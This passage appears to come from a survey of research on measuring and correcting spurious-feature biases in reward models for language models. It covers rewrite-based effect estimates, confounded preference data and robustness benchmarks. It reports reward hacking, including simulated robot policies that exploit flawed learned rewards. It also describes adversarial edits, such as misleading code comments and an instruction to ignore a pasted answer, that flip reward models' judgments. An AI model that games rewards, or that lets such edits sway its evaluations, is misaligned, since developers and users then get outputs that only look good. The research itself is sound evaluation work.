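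The appendix shows eleven of these reviews with scores from ArmoRM, and four of them begin with a vowel. For those four, the estimated effect averages −0.018 with one rewrite and +0.0001 with two. The first figure is large, given that all the scores lie between 0.05 and 0.11. In one of the four, GPT-4o corrected only the first sentence and left misspellings such as "moive" in the rest. These typos did not distort the estimate because both rewrites contained them. The rewrites can contain errors as long as they resemble each other.

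Adding typos to only one group makes this a hard test for single rewrites. If every review had contained typos, the errors of −p and +p in the top row of the table would have cancelled when averaged over groups of equal size.

The sentiment classifier experiment from the previous section used a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, as the reward model. Each of its eleven sets held 9,374 reviews, or 9,148 after the team dropped texts too long for the classifier. Half the reviews in every set were long and half were positive, but the proportions of long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative reviews varied between sets. RATE was the estimator that stayed near the presumed true effect of zero.

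A parallel experiment measured how helpfulness affects ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers for helpfulness, complexity and three other qualities. The true effect was unknown but presumably positive. As the researchers made helpful answers more likely to be complex, the naive estimate rose, while the RATE estimate stayed almost constant. The single-rewrite estimate was slightly less steady than RATE's.

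Stability is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Both rewrite methods average differences between versions of the same text, and the eleven sets mix the same four groups in different proportions, so the average can change only if those differences vary between groups. An estimator that was always 0.03 too low would still be stable, so the HelpSteer experiment could not have detected the loss of content described above. The classifier experiment is more convincing because the correct answer was approximately known.

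### Three public reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to models that ranked high on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They used film reviews from IMDB and answers from HelpSteer and ELI5, a collection from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They measured the effects of length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment in standard deviations.

The largest correction concerned length. On the naive measure, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 clearly favoured long answers. The RATE estimate was much smaller, so much of the apparent bias came from other differences between the long and short answers in the audit data. This changes the assessment of OffsetBias, which the South Korean company NCSOFT had built to correct several biases attributed to FsfairX, including length. The RATE estimates showed that OffsetBias had removed the actual length bias but also penalises complexity,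 an unintended side effect. ArmoRM showed little length bias and no complexity penalty.

Most of the difference between the one-rewrite and two-rewrite estimates on ELI5 arises because the originals are informal Reddit posts, and GPT-4o polishes them as it lengthens them. For the five short ELI5 answers in the appendix, ArmoRM's scores give an average length effect of 0.026 with one rewrite and 0.001 with two. The sign changes for one of these answers, about why people shake their limbs after stretching. The original scores 0.113, the longer version 0.127 and the second, shorter version 0.138, so the estimated effect of length is 0.014 with one rewrite and -0.011 with two.

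This example also shows a flaw in the second comparison. The original contains a leftover placeholder for a web link, which the longer version keeps and the final version drops. The two rewrites therefore differ in tidiness as well as length, as in the bottom row of the table, so some of the apparent penalty for length may be a penalty for the placeholder. Over many answers, such accidents matter only if they consistently favour one pass, but the three scores for a single answer are poor evidence about that answer.

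### Checks, alternatives and criticisms

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite. Researchers can read samples or have other models grade them, but neither method shows what the perfect counterfactual would have scored. *LIBERTy* (2026) avoids this problem by generating texts artificially. A causal model specifies how concepts influence one another, and a deterministic language model turns the concepts into text. Changing one concept and running the process again produces a counterfactual that is correct by construction. However, the change also spreads to whatever that concept influences, while RATE defines effects with everything else held fixed, so an estimate can be right by one definition and wrong by the other.

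#### Rewriting in opposite directions

A different design avoids the second pass. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, studied language models that review scientific papers. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and had two language models rewrite each one in opposite directions, always starting from the original. One version might describe the evidence more assertively and the other more cautiously. The effect is the difference between the two,

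R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

The results show why a control is needed. More formal technical language raised the reviewers' overall score by 0.142 points on average, but plainer language also raised it, by 0.034. Comparing only the plainer version with the original would suggest that reviewers reward plain language, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives formal language an advantage of 0.108. Similarly, emphasising a paper's contributions raised the score by 0.192, but playing them down also raised it, by 0.049.

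Both versions have been through the rewriter once, so the error in the bottom row of the table cannot arise. The headings problem remains, because a rewriter can still add headings in only one direction. Lost content also remains a problem, but in a different form. If shortening an answer deletes a fact, only the long version contains it, so the fact's value is counted as an effect of length. With RATE, both versions would lack the fact if the original answer was long.

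The result also depends on which model does the rewriting. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same aims and used the same reviewers. Under the standard review instructions, the gap between emphasising and downplaying the evidence was 0.30 points when GPT-5.5 wrote both versions and 0.63 when Claude Opus 4.8 did. Bolder edits will produce larger effects, and RATE has the same dependence, since "longer" can mean ten extra words or a hundred. Effect sizes from different rewriters are therefore hard to compare.

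#### What a rewrite should be compared with

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, object to counterfactual edits more generally. Any change to a variable can be worded in many ways, so every edit combines the change with a particular wording. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of a language model's answers, while paraphrasing a sentence in each question changed 14.1%. The model was evidently sensitive to wording, but the experiment provided no evidence that it was especially sensitive to gender. The team then reanalysed an earlier study that had found effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. When they compared the original edits with paraphrases that changed about as many words, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same approach did detect a gender bias in models that guess people's occupations from their biographies.

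This criticism applies most to measures that count changes regardless of direction, because random changes add up in such a count. RATE averages signed differences, so changes that raise the reward as often as they lower it cancel over a large sample. The objection about wording affects RATE more. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity in interventions is unavoidable and recommend making the instructions precise. Yang and colleagues mention another remedy, expressing the same change in several ways and checking whether the effect holds. For reward models, this would mean repeating the measurement with different instructions and rewriters.

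A program can make the edits for some features. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, add markup or swap the order of two candidate answers mechanically, and use a language model only for changes such as making a text more concise. They discard rewrites that fail automatic checks. They aim to combine the scores of a panel of language models, giving less weight to patterns in the scores that respond to superficial edits. They compare each original with a single rewrite, so the rewriter's habits affect their measurements, but this matters less for their purpose because polish is itself a superficial feature that the panel should ignore. On restaurant and business ratings from Yelp, the method reduced the average error to 0.508 points, from 0.694 for the best existing method. They also prove an upper limit on the error in the estimated pattern of sensitivity. The limit is proportional to the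 sampling error plus the systematic error, and inversely proportional to the strength of the sensitivity, so weak biases are the hardest to measure with imperfect edits.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with direct control over the model that writes the text. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into separate components, to strengthen or weaken a chosen feature as the model writes. Other properties of the text still change along with the feature, so they use a statistical adjustment to remove the variation those properties explain. The analyst therefore needs some representation of the other properties, a requirement that RATE was designed to avoid.

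#### Adding human judgments

RATE measures how much a feature changes the reward, but not how much it should. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to create pairs of answers and asked people which they preferred. It covered five features (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness), with 100 pairs for each. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored them.

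The reward models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. With 100 pairs per feature, a preference rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the study can detect large discrepancies but not small ones.

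The design has a weakness that the original method partly avoids. Bharadwaj and colleagues always strengthened the feature first and then weakened it, so the answer with less of the feature had been rewritten one more time than the other. If the extra rewrite improves an answer, the feature will look less attractive than it is, and the design has no second group of answers to offset this error. People and reward models judged the same texts, however, so their disagreements are real, but when the two answers differ in more than the intended feature, that feature may not be the cause.

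Neither study fine-tuned a policy using the reward models it measured, so a developer who finds a length effect of 0.2 standard deviations cannot yet tell from RATE how much longer a policy's answers will become after fine-tuning.

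## When sensitivity to a feature is spurious, and what preference data can show

A reward model that scores longer answers 0.2 standard deviations higher may be making an error, or it may be right, because some longer answers are better. Rewriting answers gives an estimate of a feature's effect on the score. Whether that effect is an error depends on a second quantity, the feature's effect on how good the answer is. If Q is the true reward, this is

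E[Q(x, Y(1)) − Q(x, Y(0))].

Suppose a response's reward model score and its quality are both measured on the Bradley-Terry scale. If a feature adds 0.5 to both, the model's sensitivity to it is correct. If it adds 0.5 to the score and nothing to the quality, the sensitivity is spurious. If it adds nothing to the score and 0.5 to the quality, the score omits a real improvement. A test that only looks for sensitivity would fail the model in the first case and pass the one in the third. Even if the feature's average effects on score and quality are equal, the scores may still be wrong for some kinds of prompt, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

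### Two definitions of a spurious feature

Lamparth and colleagues define "spurious" in two ways. The causal definition uses a diagram with arrows from the features of an answer to its true reward. A feature is causally spurious if no arrow runs directly from it to the true reward, so that it can affect quality only through other features on the list. The observational definition uses averages in the audit data. A feature is spurious in this sense if

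E[Q | prompt, all other listed features]

does not depend on it. Among answers to one prompt that match on everything else, knowing the feature then doesn't help to predict the quality.

Both definitions depend on which features are on the list. Suppose each relevant fact adds 0.5 points to an answer's quality and length alone adds nothing. A longer answer with two more facts is 1 point better. Length is spurious if the list includes the number of relevant facts, but not if the list contains only length and tone, because the extra facts then count as part of length's effect. An analyst therefore has to say whether an edit that lengthens an answer may also add facts.

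The two definitions agree if no unlisted factor influences both the features and the quality, each feature varies while the others stay fixed, and effects do not cancel exactly. The first condition fails if careful writers both write more and check their facts, but accuracy is not a listed feature. Length then predicts quality without causing it, so it is spurious by the causal definition but not by the observational one.

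The second condition is the overlap that regression adjustment also needs. Without it, a feature that makes answers good can count as spurious under the observational definition. If every complete answer is long and every incomplete one is short, neither feature varies among answers that match on the other, so both count as spurious, even if completeness makes the answers good. Lamparth and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that, for almost any answer and any listed feature, another answer exists that differs in that feature alone. They admit this assumption is fragile for text. For example, a five-word answer has little room for exclamation marks, so their number cannot vary freely at that length.

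They treat the causal definition as basic and the observational definition as the part of it that data can reveal. They also regard the division into spurious and relevant features as a simplification, because many features are partly informative. Length, for example, contributes directly when it makes an answer more comprehensive, but it also correlates with hedging, flattery and the padding that models produce when they lack the answer. Under the observational definition, length as a whole counts as relevant. A correction that removes the whole effect of length would therefore also remove the reward for comprehensiveness.

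### Length with and without information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the useful part of length from the rest. They model quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts the answer, and it depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and politeness, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with a measure of entropy and which tends to grow with length.

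To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard test set, in various ways, then judge each new answer against its ordinary answer to the same prompt. Repeating the ordinary answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and these answers won less than half of the comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers won and concise ones lost. GPT-4 was therefore not simply choosing the longer answer.

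The team also asked people to compare the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each kind of answer won against GPT-4's ordinary answers.

| Type of answer | Human judges | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% |

The win rate is 51 points higher for detailed answers than for concise ones with human judges, and 50 points higher with GPT-4, so GPT-4 was about as sensitive to the difference as people were.

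Hu and colleagues also scored the same answers with ten reward models, and all ten gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise ones the lowest. Across the ten models, the averages were 4.09 for detailed answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 1.16 for concise ones. The paper calls this length bias, but people ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap of 2.08 between ordinary and concise answers corresponds to people choosing the ordinary answer about 89% of the time, which matches the actual rate. The gap of 0.86 between detailed and ordinary answers corresponds to people choosing the detailed answer 70% of the time, but they did so only 62% of the time. This is only a rough check, because the ten models use different scales and the first gap ranges from 0.98 to 3.78 among them. It suggests that any excess reward for length is in the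 step from ordinary to detailed answers, and that most of the penalty for concise answers matches what readers want.

Hu and colleagues then replaced the ordinary answers with others of similar length. With human judges, concise answers now won 29.6% of comparisons and detailed ones 56.0%, so about half of the difference remained. But the team matched lengths only to within bands of 200 words, so a very short answer could still be compared with a much longer one.

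Entropy doesn't measure usefulness, which is a weakness of the split between desirability and information. Unrelated details add information in the statistical sense, so desirability has to account for relevance. Even relevant information can be unwelcome. When a prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of about 600 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

### Features that matter only in context

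Some features improve an answer in one context and ruin it in another. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such features with two probabilities from causal inference:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed, in a text that has both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in a text that has neither.

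In a film review, the title "Titanic" scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because replacing it with another title doesn't change the sentiment. The word "not" often scores high on necessity, since deleting it can reverse the meaning, but low on sufficiency, since adding it to an arbitrary review doesn't make the review negative. Joshi and colleagues measure spuriousness as 1 minus the probability of sufficiency, so they call both words spurious. Under the causal definition, only the title is spurious, because "not" directly changes the meaning. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) traces this disagreement to two ideas of a spurious correlation. One treats any correlation between a single word and the label as suspect, while the other suspects only correlations that lack a direct causal explanation.

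#### Agreement with the user

Agreement is a necessary feature of this kind. If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a good answer agrees, and changing it to disagree makes it wrong. If the user says Sydney, changing the answer to agree doesn't make it good. Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one, and compare an ideal reward model with one biased towards agreement.

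| User's claim | Effect of agreeing, ideal model | Effect of agreeing, biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | +2 |
| Wrong | −2 | +0.4 |

If users are right half the time, the average effect of agreement is 0 for the ideal model and 1.2 for the biased one. But if users are right 80% of the time, the average for the ideal model is also 1.2. An average effect of 1.2 therefore doesn't show whether a reward model is biased, and the analyst has to measure the two rows separately. A reward model invariant to agreement would have a zero in both rows and could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Invariance is appropriate for a compliment such as "Great point!", because deleting it doesn't change what the answer claims.

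Joshi and colleagues' experiments show that treating a necessary feature as irrelevant can make a model less accurate. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks the team added to some sentences, and the necessary one was the share of words the two sentences have in common. Removing information about the exclamation marks from the model's internal representation barely changed accuracy, but removing information about word overlap sharply reduced it on the hardest group of examples. The team also trained models on only one group of sentences, with the labels evenly balanced. Models trained on sentences with the exclamation marks did about equally well on those without, and vice versa. Models trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, although overlap had not predicted the label in training.

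Tests for necessary features are also hard to interpret. RoBERTa recognised 56.2% of the non-implications among high-overlap pairs in one test set and 93.6% in another. The harder set contained constructions, such as passives, that were rare in the training data, so a low score could reflect weak grammar as much as reliance on overlap. Tests of whether a reward model favours agreement with users can have the same problem. If the questions users get wrong are also more difficult, the model may favour agreement on them because it can't identify the correct answer.

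#### Hedging by an unsure model

A phrase such as "I'm not certain" is useful when the answer may be wrong and a nuisance when the answer is well founded. Suppose a hedge improves a wrong answer by 1 point, because it warns the reader, and makes a right answer 0.5 points worse. If a policy is right 80% of the time, hedging every answer lowers quality by 0.2 points on average. If it is right half the time, hedging every answer raises quality by 0.25 points on average. The correct effect of hedging therefore depends on the policy, which changes during training.

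Whether a hedge in an answer is honest depends on how confident the language model was when it wrote the answer. A lucky guess and a well-founded answer can have identical wording, and a reward model whose only input is the text must give them the same score. Correcting for a spurious feature cannot solve this problem, because the reward model lacks the relevant information.

#### A style that readers like

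Suppose people prefer answers formatted as lists, even when the content is the same. If the true reward measures what readers would choose, formatting affects it directly and the preference for lists is correct. If it measures how much readers learn, and they learn equally well from paragraphs, the same preference is spurious. Both of Lamparth and colleagues' definitions take the true reward as given, and we can't use a statistic to choose between the two meanings. Under the first meaning, the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment were mostly correct to score lists higher, because people preferred them too.

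It also matters who judges the answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis by Findeis and colleagues of two sets of human preferences, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. A rule that favours neutrality over information reproduced 58.0% of the labels it applied to in PRISM but 40.8% of those in Chatbot Arena. They also cite a study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated the same answers about mental health. The reliability of a single rater was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks. A reward model that matches one psychiatrist would therefore be wrong by another's standards.

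### What preference labels can identify

If the true reward is what people prefer, preference data might reveal it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and its two answers as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. The aim is to predict what people would choose if they saw a different prompt or different answers. Three assumptions are sufficient:

1. Consistency: the recorded label is the choice that the person makes when shown that prompt and those answers.
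2. No unobserved confounding: the texts people see are unrelated to what they would prefer.
3. Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

The share of people who chose an answer in the data then equals the share who would choose it if the texts were assigned to people at random, and we can calculate the difference in reward between the two answers from that share. This difference reflects what people prefer, including any preferences they would regret on reflection.

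Positivity fails for whole texts because almost every possible answer is missing from the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker assumptions: the reward depends on a limited set of features, and every combination of those features can occur. A new answer's reward can then be inferred from the labels of other answers with the same features. But some combinations are scarce, since complete answers are rarely succinct and answers about work are rarely informal. As in regression adjustment, a person or an algorithm must also find all the features that matter.

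#### Experts who write the prompts and judge the answers

The second assumption often fails because the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive detailed answers full of jargon, and like them. Other users ask simpler questions and might dislike the same style. Expertise influences both the texts a person sees and the choice they make, so it is a confounder. A reward model trained on these labels may learn to favour jargon for any specialised question, although the experts liked it because of their expertise. A patient who asks a specialised question about a rare disease would then receive an answer written for a doctor.

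To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preference pairs. Labellers judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other, and the two groups wrote very different prompts. Another team had added artificial labels to each part, based on the other part's standard. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar build training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share of pairs in which the standard matched the prompt type from 50% to 100%.

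They trained three reward models on fixed text representations from Llama 3, an open language model. The basic one received the standard as an extra input. The second had a shared network with a separate output for each standard. The third added a penalty that discouraged the shared network from encoding the standard, which stood in for the type of prompt. The table gives their accuracy on pairs where the standard did not match the type of prompt.

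| Matching pairs in training | Basic | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

On matching pairs, the basic model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1% as the confounding increased, so a developer who tested it only on data like the training data would have seen an improvement. The third design helped as long as the training data contained some mismatched pairs, but when 100% of the pairs matched, it did no better than the others. All three models were also given the standard the labeller was using, which ordinary preference data rarely record.

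#### Two genuine features that usually go together

A reward model can also go wrong without any spurious feature. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as

Q = 0.25 · truthfulness + 0.75 · instruction-following

and created labels from it. They then trained reward models on four sets of 15,000 pairs. The sets differed in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in following instructions.

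| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In a conflicting pair, one answer is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better. These pairs are harder even for a model trained without the correlation, but the correlation lowered accuracy on them from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice.

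The reason is that most pairs carry no information about how to weigh the two features. When one answer is better on both, any positive weights predict the right label. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

This is 50% at a correlation of 0, 28% at 0.63 and 14% at 0.9. In principle, unlimited data would still identify the weights, but with a realistic amount, a reward model can learn badly wrong weights and still predict most labels.

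### Learned rewards that test well and fail when optimised

A wrong weight does more harm once training pushes a policy toward the cases where that weight matters. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in simulated robots, where the true reward is a known formula. They used that formula to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, trained a small neural network on the labels, and trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one. The table compares how often the two policies completed the task, averaged over three training runs.

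| Task | Learned reward's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one (277 versus 124 in the feeding task, for example), so the failures were not due to weak optimisation. The failing policy had found movements that the learned reward wrongly scored very highly.

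In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it. The true reward does not depend on joint speed, but speed correlated slightly with success in the training data, and the network learned a small positive weight for it. The policy then raised the speed far beyond anything in the training data, so even the small weight produced a large reward. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the result. A small bonus for length could have a similar effect on a language model, since a policy can keep making its answers longer.

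The error in the feeding task involved a feature that the true reward does depend on, the distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed distance, which becomes negative behind the head. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the network had learned the wrong relationship between a relevant feature and the reward. The usual practice of asking whether a feature is spurious misses errors of this kind. A reward model could likewise learn that more detail is always better if no answer in its training data had too much.

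Missing information did even more damage. In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network's input included everything that affects the true reward, and 4.0% of the time when it left out the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that also lacked information about the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. Hedging poses a similar problem, because the reward model has no information about how sure the writer was.

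Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted the policy's performance. When they added noise to the labels, some reward networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Developers of language models start from a competent model and penalise it for moving away from its starting behaviour, whereas these robots had no such penalty in the main experiments. Tien and colleagues did try a penalty for leaving the training data, but performance got worse because the policy exploited errors in the network that estimated the penalty. That result is weak evidence about the KL penalty in RLHF, which developers can calculate directly from the probabilities of the trained and starting models. The main finding, that a reward can be highly accurate on comparisons and still be useless to optimise, does not depend on the robots resembling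 language models.

### Recovering the non-spurious part

Under stronger assumptions, an algorithm can provably separate the spurious part of a text from the rest. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that every prompt and answer arises from hidden variables, such as topic, accuracy and tone. They prove one result for a known source of bias and another for an unknown source.

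#### When the source of bias is known

The first theorem assumes that the developer has measured a proxy for the bias, S, such as length or the presence of a phrase. Hidden variables count as non-spurious if they are statistically independent of S, and as spurious otherwise. The theorem also requires that the text determine the hidden variables exactly and that the distribution of the spurious ones change sufficiently with S, which needs to take only two values. A model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S can then recover all the information in the non-spurious variables and none from the spurious ones, so a reward model trained on the recovered variables is invariant to S.

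Being independent of S is different from being relevant to quality. In the earlier worked example, long answers were correct twice as often as short ones, so correctness depends statistically on length. If S is length, correctness therefore counts as spurious under the theorem, and the guarantee no longer covers it. All partly informative features have this problem. The theorem suits a feature that is unrelated to quality in the data, such as a phrase inserted at random.

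#### When the source of bias is unknown

The second theorem uses differences between labellers. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. Suppose one labeller responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery. What they share is accuracy and clarity. Ng and colleagues prove that the shared variables are recoverable if the texts and the labellers' weights vary enough. The shared variables are exactly the non-spurious ones under two further conditions:

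- every labeller responds to every genuine merit
- no spurious feature influences all the labellers.

Both conditions are doubtful for language models' answers. A lay reader may not notice whether a medical answer gives the right dose, and the method would then discard correct dosage as a feature because not everyone responds to it. Conversely, Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature that sways everyone is indistinguishable from a genuine one. Confident tone could easily be a spurious feature of this kind. The theorem also starts from each labeller's rewards, while preference data record only which answer won. In addition, the theorem requires data that show which labeller gave each label.

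#### Tests of the method

Ng and colleagues tested only the case where the source of bias is known. On artificial data, the recovered and true variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. For a test on text, they used questions in which the user suggests an answer, and inserted "Yes, you are right." into 80% of the correct answers to users who were right and 20% of the wrong answers to users who were wrong. They then varied these percentages in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model and 49% for random scores.

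The improvement is large, but the training data don't meet the theorem's condition. The inserted phrase occurs mostly with correct answers, so correctness is not independent of it. The result is evidence that the method can work in practice, at least when the bias is a fixed phrase, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

### What randomised prompts and deliberately varied answers would add

Many of these problems come from the way developers collect preference data, so collecting it differently could solve some of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider randomised experiments the gold standard. If developers assign prompts to labellers at random, a labeller's expertise can no longer influence which texts they see, and the second assumption holds by design. However, labellers must then judge answers to questions they didn't ask and may not understand.

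Randomised prompts don't remove disagreement between groups. Suppose 80% of doctors and 30% of other readers prefer a technical version of an answer. With equal numbers of both, 55% of the labels favour it, a rate that matches neither group. To estimate the two preferences separately, developers also need to record which group each labeller belongs to.

Randomising prompts also doesn't separate features that occur together in the answers. If complete answers are nearly always long, completeness and length remain confounded for every labeller, even with random assignment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore also propose generating two answers that differ in a single feature and using people's choices between them as a standard for the feature's effect on the score. Detecting a small effect requires many judgments. If 57% of people would choose the version with the feature, roughly 400 independent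 judgments give an 80% chance of distinguishing that preference from an even split.

When a feature matters only in certain contexts, the design has to vary the context as well as the feature. To test the effect of agreeing with the user, developers need prompts where the user is right and prompts where the user is wrong, each with one answer that agrees and one that disagrees. To learn how people weigh two merits, they need pairs in which the merits conflict, and ordinary sampling rarely produces these. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest choosing new comparisons where the model is least certain instead of collecting them at random.

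They also recommend asking labellers for short explanations of their choices. Unlike the label alone, an explanation can show that a labeller chose the longer answer because it included a fact the shorter one lacked. But people are not always aware of what influenced them, so a labeller swayed by a confident tone may sincerely cite accuracy. Pairs in which one answer is a rewrite of the other in a different tone would reveal that influence, provided the rewrite changed nothing else.

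## How sensitive current reward models are to superficial features

Researchers use three kinds of controlled test to measure how much reward models respond to superficial features. Suppose correctness adds c points to an answer's reward and a feature such as headings adds s points.

- **Matched pairs** are two versions of one answer that differ only in the feature. The difference in reward is s.
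- **Meaning-preserving transformations** make the same change to both answers in a preference pair. If the change moves both rewards equally, it cancels and the ranking stays the same. A reversed ranking means that it affected the two answers differently.
- **Tests of style against correctness** give the feature to the wrong answer and withhold it from the correct one. The reward model ranks the pair correctly only if c is greater than s.

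Only matched pairs measure s alone. A reward model that fails a test of style against correctness may have a large s or a small c.

### Rewording both answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to the preference pairs in RewardBench. Some follow a fixed template, some imitate everyday noise such as typing errors, and others target programming, mathematics or safety questions. The paper tested ten models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven were reward models that score one answer at a time, and three were language models that read both answers and name the better one.

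The table shows accuracy before and after seven of the transformations. Skywork-Reward (Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2) scores single answers, and Skywork-Critic (Llama-3.1-70B) compares two.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward | Skywork-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 93% → 92% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
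| Correct answer pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 95% → 81% |
| Correct and wrong maths answers swap formats | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

The last two rows differ only in which program carries which comment. Comments don't affect what a program does. Putting the same comment in both programs left accuracy unchanged, but opposite comments made both models choose the wrong program most of the time.

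A model could score well on the original RewardBench maths data by recognising the format, because every correct answer has its result in a box and every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. Skywork-Reward's accuracy fell by 22 points when the formats were swapped, so part of its original score came from the format.

Other losses in accuracy are harder to interpret. A paraphrase can drop a detail that made one answer better. Look-alike letters appear unchanged to a human reader, but the model receives different characters and may not recognize the words. A transformation can also raise accuracy. The reward model QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 71% to 83% when the team appended empty phrases such as "and true is true" to the texts.

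The test also misses any change that raises or lowers both rewards equally. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the rewards a great deal but barely affected accuracy. The transformations also changed how the models ranked, and the scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

### Setting style against correctness

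*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on 1,327 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and programming, each with a correct and a wrong answer. For mathematics and programming, GPT-4o answered repeatedly, and the team kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and people checked the results. GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

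Pairing each of three correct versions with each of three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three of them ("easy"), both answers have the same style in three ("normal"), and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in three ("hard"). In the notation above, the reward gaps are c + s, c and c − s, respectively.

One of their examples shows how a small s can decide the result. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat. Wrongly replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

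Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The model with the best average score was correct in only 46.6% of hard comparisons and 28.4% of hard mathematics comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) later reported much higher scores for a series of models trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked together. The last model in the table also learned from discarded pairs whose labels the team had reversed.

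| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
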